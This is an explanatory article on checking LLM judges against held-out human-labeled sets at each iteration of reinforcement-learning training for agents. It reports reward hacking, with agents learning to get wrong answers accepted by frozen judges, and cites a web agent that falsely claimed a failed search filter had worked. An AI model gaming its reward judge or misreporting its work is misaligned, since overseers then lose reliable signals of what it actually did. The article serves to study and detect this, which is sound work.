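# Re-scoring held-out human-labeled sets at every training iteration

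## The training loop and why its judge is checked against people

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for example by running tests on code the model has written. For many others, such as summarizing a text or helping a shopper find the right sofa, no simple rule can determine whether the model did well. Paying people to grade every attempt is rarely practical when one training run produces tens of thousands of them. Developers therefore often use a second language model, the judge, to grade the attempts, and train the first model, the agent, on the judge's scores.

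Training with a judge works only as long as its verdicts match what people would have decided. A match at the start may not last, because training changes the agent and, in some setups, the judge. Re-scoring is a way to watch for this. Developers set aside items that people have already judged, run the judge on them again after every round of training, and track how often it agrees with the people.

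### One iteration of a web agent's training

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as an agent that reads screenshots and text to carry out tasks on live websites. The first stage of training took 90 iterations. In each iteration, the agent attempted 48 tasks five times each, the judge scored the attempts, and the training software updated the agent. Researchers also call the agent's current version the policy.

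One task was to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. In the attempt that Yang and colleagues print, the agent typed "dentist" into a health directory, filtered the results to five stars, and answered with a dentist 0.2 miles away. But it had never entered the zip code, and the site was measuring distance from Quincy, Washington. The address in the agent's answer had a different zip code, 98848.

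The judge, GPT-4.1 by default, received the task, the final answer, a log of the agent's actions with the browser's feedback, and three recent screenshots. Its prompt required reasoning followed by a verdict of SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. For the dentist attempt, the judge's reasoning was that the search had stayed in Quincy, and its verdict was NOT SUCCESS. A short program converted that verdict to a reward of 0; SUCCESS would have earned 1. Attempts that never reached a final answer got 0 without going to the judge, and attempts that failed because of repeated formatting errors got −1.

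The update then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the words and actions of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose two of five attempts at the dentist task had succeeded. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. If the judge had also wrongly passed the Quincy answer, that answer's advantage would have been +0.82 instead of −0.82, and the agent would have learned to skip the zip code. The advantage of the two real successes would also have dropped to +0.82. When all five attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the software discards the group.

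The agent then starts the next batch of tasks with its new weights. A typical run needed 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rewards during training rose higher than before, but the agent's success rate on a separate benchmark fell well below that of the other runs. This is reward hacking, in which the agent learns what the judge accepts instead of how to do the task. However, GPT-4.1 scored that benchmark, so the experiment compares one model's judgments with another's.

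In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained the same phone-operating agent on several sources of reward and measured how often each source agreed with human annotators. A judge built on GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 92.2% of attempts, and the agent trained on it solved 45.4% of the easier tasks at its best. Judges built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both agreed on 88.8%, and their agents reached 42.6% and 39.9%. A rule-based checker scored higher on both measures (94.6% and 54.6%), but it also graded the finished agents, which favors the agent trained on it. The comparison among the three judges avoids this bias but is small, with one simulated phone environment and three random seeds per judge.

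### Verdicts on one output and verdicts on two

The web agent's judge gives a pointwise verdict, meaning that it rates a single output on its own. The rating may be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale. One baseline method in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the judge answers "Yes" and 0 otherwise. Some judges can also abstain. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained another web agent with a judge that could answer "website failure" when a page had broken through no fault of the agent, and they excluded those attempts from training.

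A pairwise verdict states which of two outputs is better. It is often easier to give, and it leaves open whether either output is any good. To turn preferences into rewards, developers commonly train a reward model, a network that assigns each output a number r, so that the numbers reproduce the preferences. The usual assumption is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Scores can also be converted into preferences. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this by pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of several answers. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, produces both a helpfulness score for each of two responses and a forced ranking.

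The human labels must take the same form as the judge's verdicts, so a pass/fail judge needs pass/fail labels and a pairwise judge needs preferences. The form also determines which changes in the judge the check can detect. If a judge starts scoring every answer one point higher, its rankings stay the same, but some answers that used to fail now pass.

### Frozen judges, retrained judges and self-judging agents

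In the simplest loop the judge is frozen, meaning its weights and instructions stay the same throughout training. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on chemistry models, gives the usual reason: if the judge changes during training, the agent's target changes too, which can destabilize learning.

A frozen judge can still come to agree less with people, because the agent's outputs change during training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze this problem in reward models, which learn from outputs the agent produced before reinforcement learning began. As training goes on, the agent's outputs look less like those examples and the scores become less accurate. The scores keep rising while quality, as people would rate it, stalls or declines. Ackermann and colleagues show that even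 with unlimited examples from the starting agent, the reward model that fits those examples best is generally not the one that fits the later agent's outputs best. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls "judge drift", in judges that monitor deployed systems. A fixed judge agrees less with people over time because the cases it scores have changed.

The Indian-language project had this problem. Its developers trained a judge and then optimized the model against it. The share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% when the answer should have been in English, and the model often just copied the source text. The developers had compared their judge only with labels from other models, never with the preferences of people who speak the languages.

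Other developers retrain the judge alongside the agent so that it can still score the agent's outputs well as they change. In *ARCO* (2026), an evaluator writes criteria for each step of a task and scores the step against them, and both agent and evaluator learn from the same batch of attempts. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the judge in stages without collecting new labels. They give more weight to old human comparisons of outputs that the current agent would be likely to produce.

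When the judge is retrained, the same answer may get a different verdict in iteration 10 than it got in iteration 1, and whether the new verdict is better depends on the retraining data. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of self-improving driving and robot policies, reports that a judge retrained on data without failures could no longer detect failures. Five ready-made judges from outside the loop did not have this problem, but they were less reliable at deciding whether to keep or discard a new policy. The best of them matched a programmed success test in 27 of 38 cases, compared with 35 for the loop's own classifier.

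*EvoLM* (2026) uses a judge that is partly frozen and partly retrained. The model that issues the verdicts stays frozen, but it works from a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model writes for each question. The developers alternate between retraining this second model and training the agent. For re-scoring, this counts as a retrained judge because a new rubric can change the verdict on an old answer.

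Finally, one model can be both agent and judge. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the policy graded its own answers, and on four benchmarks the results came close to those from training with much larger judges. If the judging copy follows the agent's updates, every update to the agent also changes the judge. An agent that drifts toward, say, long and confident answers may then also come to grade such answers more highly, and nothing inside the loop would reveal it. If the judge is instead a frozen copy of the agent's starting point, as in the yes/no baseline above, it stays the same while the agent changes.

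### From a single test to a repeated one

Researchers were testing automatic graders against human judgments before they used language models as judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected people's choices between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and trained a summarizer on the reward model's scores. They also found that the reward model predicted human preferences better than ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports the standard version of this test, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the summary or reply the person preferred.

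In that work, reward models trained on AI-generated preferences also had lower pairwise accuracy than those trained on human preferences, yet the resulting agents did about as well on two tasks and better on a third. A judge's agreement with people is related to its usefulness in training but does not fully determine it.

Developers usually ran such a test once, before training, and many still do. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) validated its judge on 296 human-labeled attempts at phone tasks, found 90% accuracy in English and 89% in Chinese, and went ahead with training on that basis. Kar and colleagues report a single figure of 88% agreement for their web judge.

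A single test covers only the outputs that were in it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores nothing but the current agent's outputs, so accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs can mislead. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) offers a striking case. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft on the left, and before training the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. During training its agreement with the correct labels was between 0.60 and 0.69. A beginning agent hardly ever lands, so the judge had to choose between one crash and another, which the earlier test had not covered. (The agents did pick up the requirement in the end, another reason not to equate agreement with success.)

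Stiennon and colleagues had already noted that their steps could be repeated in cycles. When training runs in iterations, developers can test the judge after each one, which gives a series of accuracy figures instead of a single figure. The human-labeled items used for these tests are called the gold set. Developers do not use these items to train the agent or the judge, or to revise the judge's prompt. Someone who rewords the prompt until agreement on the gold set improves has fitted the judge to those items, and the result is then little evidence of how well the judge does on others. The set may include fixed items, which stay the same across iterations, and fresh items, which are newly labeled outputs of the current agent. Re-scoring means running the judge on the gold set after each iteration and computing the agreement rate, the share of items on which its verdict matches the human label.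 If the judge matches people on 264 of 300 items, the rate is 88%.

In much of this literature, the word "gold" refers to a model. Ackermann and colleagues use it for a large reward model that stands in for people, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains its judges to match a "gold-standard judge" that is itself a language model. GPT-4.1 labeled the 500 held-out attempts in *OpenWebRL*. Model-labeled sets are cheap to produce and useful for controlled experiments, but they cannot expose a mistake that the judge and the labeling model both make. Human-labeled sets exist for some kinds of agent. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) provides more than 1,300 web-agent attempts with expert labels, and Wang and colleagues provide 931 phone-agent attempts.

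Anyone using the method has to choose an agreement metric, estimate the highest agreement to expect, and decide how many labels to collect. The plain agreement rate is easy to understand but can make a bad judge look good. If 90% of the attempts in a gold set are failures, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with people 90% of the time.

The ceiling matters because people disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues found that pairs of annotators gave the same success label on phone tasks 88.4% of the time. Taste plays a larger part in judging summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own team agreed in 73% of comparisons. A judge that agreed with people 75% of the time would therefore be poor for phone tasks but perhaps as good as one can hope for with summaries.

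On a gold set of 100 items, a fall from 88% to 85% is a net loss of three correct verdicts, which chance alone could easily produce if the items are new each time. A larger set can reveal a smaller fall, but people have to spend time labeling every added item, and they have to repeat that work at each iteration that uses fresh items.

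## How a re-scoring round is run

Most of the work in re-scoring comes before training starts, when people read and label the gold set. After that, a script can run each round as a short routine. The full procedure has eight steps.

1. Draw items at random from the kind of outputs the judge will score in training. Note which task each item belongs to, and take only one or a few attempts per task.
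2. Write down what counts as a success, and give the raters and the judge the same rule.
3. Have at least two people label each item, or each item in a random part of the set, without seeing each other's labels.
4. Hide the judge's verdict from the raters, along with the iteration that produced the item.
5. Decide before labeling starts how raters should record ties and unclear cases, and who will settle disagreements. Keep the original labels as well as the final one.
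6. Store the set away from the training data and from anyone who revises the judge's prompt.
7. After each update, run the judge on the whole set. Use the same prompt, order of answers and sampling settings every time, and make them match the ones used in training.
8. Save the judge's verdict on every item, not just the average.

Developers repeat steps 1 to 5 whenever they add fresh items.

### Rules, blinding and disagreements

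A judge that isn't given the human labelers' rule can disagree with them simply because it applies a different standard. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave its labelers a strict rule for attempts at computer tasks and put the same rule in the judge's prompt. An attempt failed if the agent did not obtain or check its answer on the computer, even if the answer was right. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators checked whether the computer ended up in the state the instruction asked for and whether the agent had caused harmful side effects. A judge whose prompt mentions only the instruction would tend to pass attempts that completed the task but damaged something else.

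Blinding keeps the labels independent of the judge. A rater who has seen the judge's verdict may go along with it in doubtful cases, which inflates the agreement rate. A rater who knows that an output comes from a late iteration may expect it to be good. With fresh items, developers can shuffle outputs from several iterations into one batch so that raters can't infer the iteration from the order.

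Labeling everything twice is expensive, so some projects do it only for a sample. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how computer-using agents recover from errors, a second annotator labeled 30% of the attempts by three agents, spread across the task categories. The two annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of these attempts, depending on the agent. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator labeled only one agent's attempts on one of the five benchmarks and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. A sample spread over the whole set is more useful, since people may agree less on some kinds of task than on others.

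Projects settle disagreements between annotators in different ways. Wang and colleagues had annotators discuss each case until they agreed on a label, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used a third annotator, and Sun and colleagues had two senior reviewers examine the attempt together. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents plan safely, dropped the disputed items. In a blinded check of 216 attempts, its two annotators agreed on 210, and the automatic evaluator matched them on 202 of those, or 96.2%. Including the six disputed attempts would have put the figure between 93.5% and 96.3%.

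Dropping six items makes little difference, but in other sets the judge makes the most errors on the disputed items. Sun and colleagues built a subset of 284 difficult attempts, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. The best judge was right on 89.7% of the full set and 69.7% of this subset. Testing a judge on a gold set without such items would miss many of its errors.

Settled labels can also be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 attempts that *AgentRewardBench* lists as successes and rejected eight. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mobile one. Developers who find such errors during training can correct them, but they should recompute the agreement rate for all earlier iterations. They should also check items where the judge agrees with the label,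 because corrections limited to disagreements can only raise the agreement rate.

### Why every verdict goes in the log

Suppose agreement on 300 items falls from 264 to 255 between two iterations. The judge may have lost nine correct verdicts and gained none, which would be very unlikely by chance, or lost 39 and gained 30, which could easily happen by chance. The averages are 88% and 85% in both cases. A paired test, covered in a later section, needs the number of losses and gains, which can't be worked out from the averages.

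Running the old judge again later is not a safe substitute. Developers may have overwritten its weights, and a judge that runs on another company's servers may have changed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that providers sometimes update such models without notice.

Their log is a good template. It has one record for each judgment, containing the verdict and the judge's reasoning and raw response, filed by judge, benchmark, item, run and answer order. A re-scoring log also needs to record the training iteration, the versions of the judge, prompt and labels, and the task each item came from.

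### The judge's own randomness

The log will show some verdicts changing even when nobody has changed the judge. A language model normally picks each word at random, favoring likelier words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but small differences in how the servers do the arithmetic can still change the result.

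In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The verdict never changed for about a third of the pairs, but for eight of the 29, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

Two single runs differ more than 13.6% of the time, because either one may give the minority verdict. Based on the per-pair figures for GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, two runs would disagree at least 18% of the time. At temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

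These numbers are probably higher than most gold sets would give. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so the figures include any effect of order. Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges, many of them newer and larger, at temperature 0 with three to five runs per item. Single runs matched the judge's majority verdict an average of 96.9% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, and 95.0% on the harder JudgeBench. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same agent's attempt at temperature 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

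Changing the judge's setup can affect its verdicts more than running it again does. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, 9.9% of verdicts changed on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. If developers make such a change partway through training, they may mistake its effect for drift in the judge.

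Repeated judging also doesn't correct a consistent error. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, yet it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

### What repeated judging buys

An agreement rate is uncertain for two reasons. Another draw of items might have been easier or harder for the judge, and another run on the same items might have given different verdicts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for scores on any test. Applied to agreement, with n items that the judge scores K times each, his formula is

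variance of the agreement rate = (V_items + V_judge / K) / n

Let x be the probability that the judge's verdict on an item matches the label. V_items is the variance of x across items, and V_judge is the variance between repeated judgments of the same item, x(1 − x), averaged over items. Judging each item more times reduces only V_judge's contribution to the variance of the measured agreement rate, while adding items reduces both contributions.

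In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_items is 1/12 and V_judge is 1/6. Two judgments per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of judgments can cut it by more than two thirds.

A useful judge is steadier than that. Suppose it always gives the same verdict on 80% of items, made up of 74% where it matches the label and 6% where it does not. On the other 20%, each run has a 70% chance of matching. The expected agreement rate is 88%, and two runs differ on 8.4% of items, in line with Sun and colleagues' result. V_judge is then 0.042 and V_items 0.0636. For 300 items, this gives:

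| Judgments per item | Standard error of the agreement rate (points) | Standard error of the change between two rounds, if the judge has not changed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1.46 | 0 |

The standard error is the typical size of the random error. Judging each item three times somewhat reduces the standard error of the agreement rate itself, but further judgments barely reduce it. Reaching a standard error of 1.61 points with one judgment per item would take about 408 items, so the extra runs replace about a hundred human-labeled items.

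Repeated judgments help much more for detecting a change in agreement. Both rounds use the same items, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them equally and cancels out. With one judgment per item, an unchanged judge's measured agreement will still shift by a point or two between rounds, but five judgments per item usually reduce this to less than a point. If the judge has changed, it will have changed more on some items than on others, so the measured change also depends on which items are in the set. Only a larger set reduces that part of the error.

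Repeats also cost money. Yang and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents per call for their web agent's judge. At that price, scoring 300 items once after each of 90 iterations costs about $340. Scoring them three times per iteration costs about $1,020, nearly twice what the judge cost in training.

Developers should average the repeated judgments rather than take a majority vote, unless training also uses a majority vote. In the example above, the majority of three verdicts would match the label on 89.7% of items instead of 88%, but the agent would still be learning from single verdicts that are right 88% of the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly notes that voting changes the expected test score, while averaging does not.

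Lowering the temperature only for re-scoring has a similar drawback, because it measures a judge that the agent never encounters. It may not even make the agreement rate more precise. In Miller's example with evenly spread items, the judge at temperature 0 always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. V_judge drops to zero but V_items triples to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single judgment at the old temperature, and repeated judgments can no longer reduce it.

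Averaging over neighboring iterations reduces noise with fewer resources. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks, averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. In re-scoring, however, a sudden drop in agreement takes several iterations to show fully in the average. Wang also notes that a curve of scores on the same questions doesn't show the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A smooth line of agreement rates on fixed items may therefore look more precise than it is.

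### Gold sets for agents

A rater labeling a chat reply reads a prompt and one or two answers, but a rater labeling an agent's attempt has to follow its trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, thought and did. These records average 57,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in *AMA-Bench*, a test of agents' memory (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists two collections of conversations for comparison, which average 9,000 and 17,000 tokens. The agent records also contain a lot of computer output, such as tables and web page code.

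Sun and colleagues' annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in attempts of up to 100 steps. Labeling the 1,019 attempts in the final set took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per attempt, including three independent labels and later reviews. Failed attempts were much longer than successful ones, so leaving out long attempts to save time would disproportionately remove failures.

Raters should see the whole record even if the judge does not. By default, the judges in that study received only the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Removing the text changed 22.7% of their verdicts, far more than any change to the screenshots did. A judge that relies so much on the agent's own account is easy to mislead. In one *AgentRewardBench* attempt, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the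 judge accepted the claim. A rater needs the screenshots to catch such a false claim, and developers have to save them during the attempt because a live website may look different later.

Labeling such records takes people who know how agents and their software work. The six annotators for *AgentRewardBench* researched web agents and could open the websites themselves when the screenshots were not enough. Scripts that check the result are cheaper but can be too rigid. The benchmarks' scripts passed only 55.9% of the attempts that these experts considered successful, in some cases because the agent had answered in a full sentence instead of the exact phrase.

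The failures that matter most may be rare. If 5% of attempts end with a false claim of success, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, too few to tell whether the judge is getting worse at catching them. Developers can include more of these attempts in the gold set, as long as they weight the results by how often each kind of attempt occurs in the agent's outputs. Suppose suspicious attempts make up 10% of the agent's outputs but half of the gold set, and the judge agrees with people on 70% of them and on 92% of the rest. The unweighted average is 81%, but the agreement rate for the agent's actual outputs is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 92%, or 89.8%.

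Three public sets offer human success labels for about a thousand attempts each:

| Set | Attempts | Labels per attempt | How disagreements were settled | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | 1,302 on websites | One for most, two for one agent's attempts on one benchmark | Discussion | 17% to 33%, depending on the agent |
| Wang and colleagues | 931 on phones | Two to four | Discussion | 53% |
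| Sun and colleagues | 1,019 on websites, phones and desktop computers | Three | Two senior reviewers | 43% |

The number of attempts overstates how much independent evidence a set contains. Wang and colleagues' 931 attempts cover only 289 tasks, and attempts at the same task often succeed or fail for the same reason. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

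A public set can save developers months of labeling, but its attempts come from other agents, and a recent judge may have been trained on its labels. It therefore works best alongside a smaller set of attempts by the developers' own agent. *AgentRewardBench* is split into two parts with separate tasks, with 196 attempts for development and 1,106 for testing. Developers can use the smaller part to improve the judge's prompt and keep the larger one as the gold set.

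## What fixed items and fresh items each measure

An item in a gold set is a task and one output, such as a recorded attempt to find a dentist. If the items and their labels stay the same throughout training, the judge's agreement with the labels can change only when the judge changes. Apart from its own randomness, a frozen judge will agree with the labels as often after iteration 90 as it did before training, whatever the agent has learned. Fresh items come from the current agent, so agreement on them also changes when the agent's outputs change.

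If the current agent attempts the same 200 held-out tasks after every iteration, the items are still fresh, because each round produces new attempts that people have to label.

The judge can be frozen or updated, and the items can be fixed or fresh, which gives four kinds of check:

| | Fixed items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | Detects only accidental changes to the judge, such as an edited prompt or an unannounced update by the provider | Detects changes in the agent's outputs that make the judge right more or less often, including outputs that exploit its errors |
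| Updated judge | Detects whether updates have made the judge better or worse on old outputs | Detects whether the judge is right about the outputs it now rewards, but not whether the judge or the agent caused a change |

Scoring fixed items with a frozen judge mainly tests whether the setup has stayed the same. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.1 graded the same 60 human-labeled dialogues three times, and only one label changed between runs. One changed label moves the agreement rate by 1.7 points, so a shift of five points would suggest that the judge or its prompt had changed. But a steady rate is no evidence that the agent has not learned to fool the judge.

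Fixed items become more informative when developers update the judge, but a fall in agreement on them is not always bad. A judge refitted to the current agent may lose some accuracy on old outputs, because the best judge for current outputs is generally not the best for old ones. In a small demonstration by Ackermann and colleagues, the agent's actions were points on a plane, and refitting a tiny judge after 200,000 samples made it more accurate around the agent's new position.

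New errors on old outputs may do little harm if the agent no longer produces those outputs. But some old outputs are failures that the judge still has to recognize, and the retrained judge in *Keep or Roll Back?* lost that ability. Developers should check which verdicts changed before deciding whether a drop in the score matters.

Fresh items show how accurate the judge is on current outputs, but one round of labels can't show what caused its errors. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing agents for rule violations, a language-model judge supplied part of the training reward. Two annotators found violations in 42 of 207 cases from evaluation episodes, while the judge reported violations in 159. The judge agreed with the annotators on only 40% of the cases, whereas a judge that never reported a violation would have agreed on 80%. Without labels from before training, we can't tell whether the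 judge was this strict from the start.

### How agents learned to fool frozen judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on grade-school arithmetic problems, with frozen judges supplying the reward. The judge received the problem and the trained model's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". Wang measured the judge's errors with a program that compared the trained model's final answer with an answer key. Because this comparison didn't rely on human judgment, the judge could be checked throughout training.

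In one pairing, a judge with 3 billion parameters graded an agent with 0.5 billion. Before training, at a threshold that accepted 80% of the agent's right answers, the judge also accepted 27% of the wrong ones. Between steps 101 and 150, it accepted 86% of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted had already passed 63% by step 34 in each of the four training runs.

On 200 held-out problems, the same judge accepted 57% of the agent's answers before training and 91% at step 150, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. At least 66% of the final answers must therefore have been wrong but accepted, so the judge agreed with the answer key on at most 34% of them. The judge's agreement with the key on a saved set of the starting agent's answers would not have changed.

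Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one example, the larger agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave this answer a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

A fixed set could still have given some warning, because the judges were already accepting wrong answers before training. Across 12 pairings of agent and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less later (the rank correlation was −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Larger judges within a model family were also fooled less. With the smaller agent, the Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers.

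The starting error rate did not determine how far a judge would deteriorate. A Llama judge accepted 28% of the smaller agent's wrong answers before training and 76% later, while an OLMo judge of similar size went from 27% to 89%. Wang had only two to four runs per pairing and could not say precisely what determines how fast a judge deteriorates.

The agents may also have failed to improve for reasons other than the judge. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the larger agent gained 5.4 points on held-out problems, but the smaller one gained only 2.2, which could be chance. The rise in accepted wrong answers is clearer evidence against the judges than the agents' lack of progress. All the judges answered with a single word and no reasoning, so judges that check the arithmetic first may accept fewer wrong answers.

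### Why old error rates do not carry over

Developers can measure a judge's error rates once, on labeled outputs, and use them to correct its verdicts on every later version of the agent, but only if those rates stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) works out what happens when they change. Its analysis compares different agents, but it applies equally to an early and a late version of one agent.

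The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of real failures it fails:

corrected success rate = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Let s₀ and t₀ be the sensitivity and specificity on the old outputs, s and t those on the new outputs, and θ the agent's true success rate. With enough data, the corrected rate will be off by

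bias = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Suppose the judge passed 85% of successes and failed 90% of failures on the old outputs. The agent now succeeds half the time, but its attempts are longer, and the judge passes only 60% of the successes. The bias is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.85) / 0.75, or about −17 points, so the corrected success rate would be 33% instead of 50%.

Such a drop in sensitivity is plausible for agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of *AgentRewardBench* in which a GPT-4o judge recognized 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts and 36% among the longest. They did not rerun the analysis, and length may not be the cause, since long attempts probably differ in other ways. Still, an agent that learns to take more steps could lower a frozen judge's agreement with people without exploiting the judge.

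In a simulation of four agents, the correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. A method that uses human labels on a random sample of each agent's outputs reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points. It predicts a label for every output, then uses the errors on the human-labeled ones to adjust the average prediction. Because the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a second simulation, with 48 kinds of attempts, labeling 12% of the outputs reduced the typical error to about two points.

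These simulations use accurate labels, and real annotators would add some error. But the formula holds for any judge whose error rates vary with the output, so developers need at least some labels on the current agent's outputs.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained agent

A judge's agreement with people matters in training because it is supposed to produce a better agent. Several experiments have tested this by measuring a judge's accuracy on a set of outputs, training an agent on the judge's rewards, and evaluating the agent. The experiments below all use a model as the reference.

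In an early example, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served as the reference for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. For every pair, they compared the reward model's accuracy with the improvement of an agent trained on it, measured as a fraction of what training on the reference itself would have achieved.

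The rank correlation was 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.75 for a simpler method in which the agent generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce agents of quite different quality.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy predicts better when the test answers come from the model that is about to be trained. It predicted slightly better for reinforcement learning (0.65) but not for the simpler method (0.64). The quality of the answers mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because training moves the agent toward very good answers. A gold set of good and terrible answers would not test the distinctions the judge has to make later.

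*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers one explanation for the loose relationship. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs, but learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. The paper measures this spread as reward variance, the average squared distance of rewards from their mean, over the outputs the agent is likely to produce. If these outputs all get nearly the same reward, the agent has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

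The paper proves a lower limit on the time an agent needs to improve by a given amount. The limit is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow if the variance is low enough.

To test this, the researchers trained an agent with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models. Five had learned from different mixtures of the agent's own starting outputs and outputs from a public dataset. The sixth ranked every pair exactly as the reference did, but with its scores squeezed close together. Four of the six show the pattern:

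| Reward model | Accuracy on the agent's starting outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the agent's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained half on each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfect ranker improved the agent more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training data, the agent's gain on the reference had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the agent's outputs. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the researchers deliberately built a perfect ranker that improves the agent slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important in longer training,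 where the agents trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

The table also shows that a fixed set from elsewhere can be misleading. The reward model trained only on public data scores best of the five on that data and worst on the agent's outputs. Training the agent with reward models like this worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues may have seen less benefit from using the agent's own outputs because their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, and a model with more wrong labels is likely to do worse on any set.

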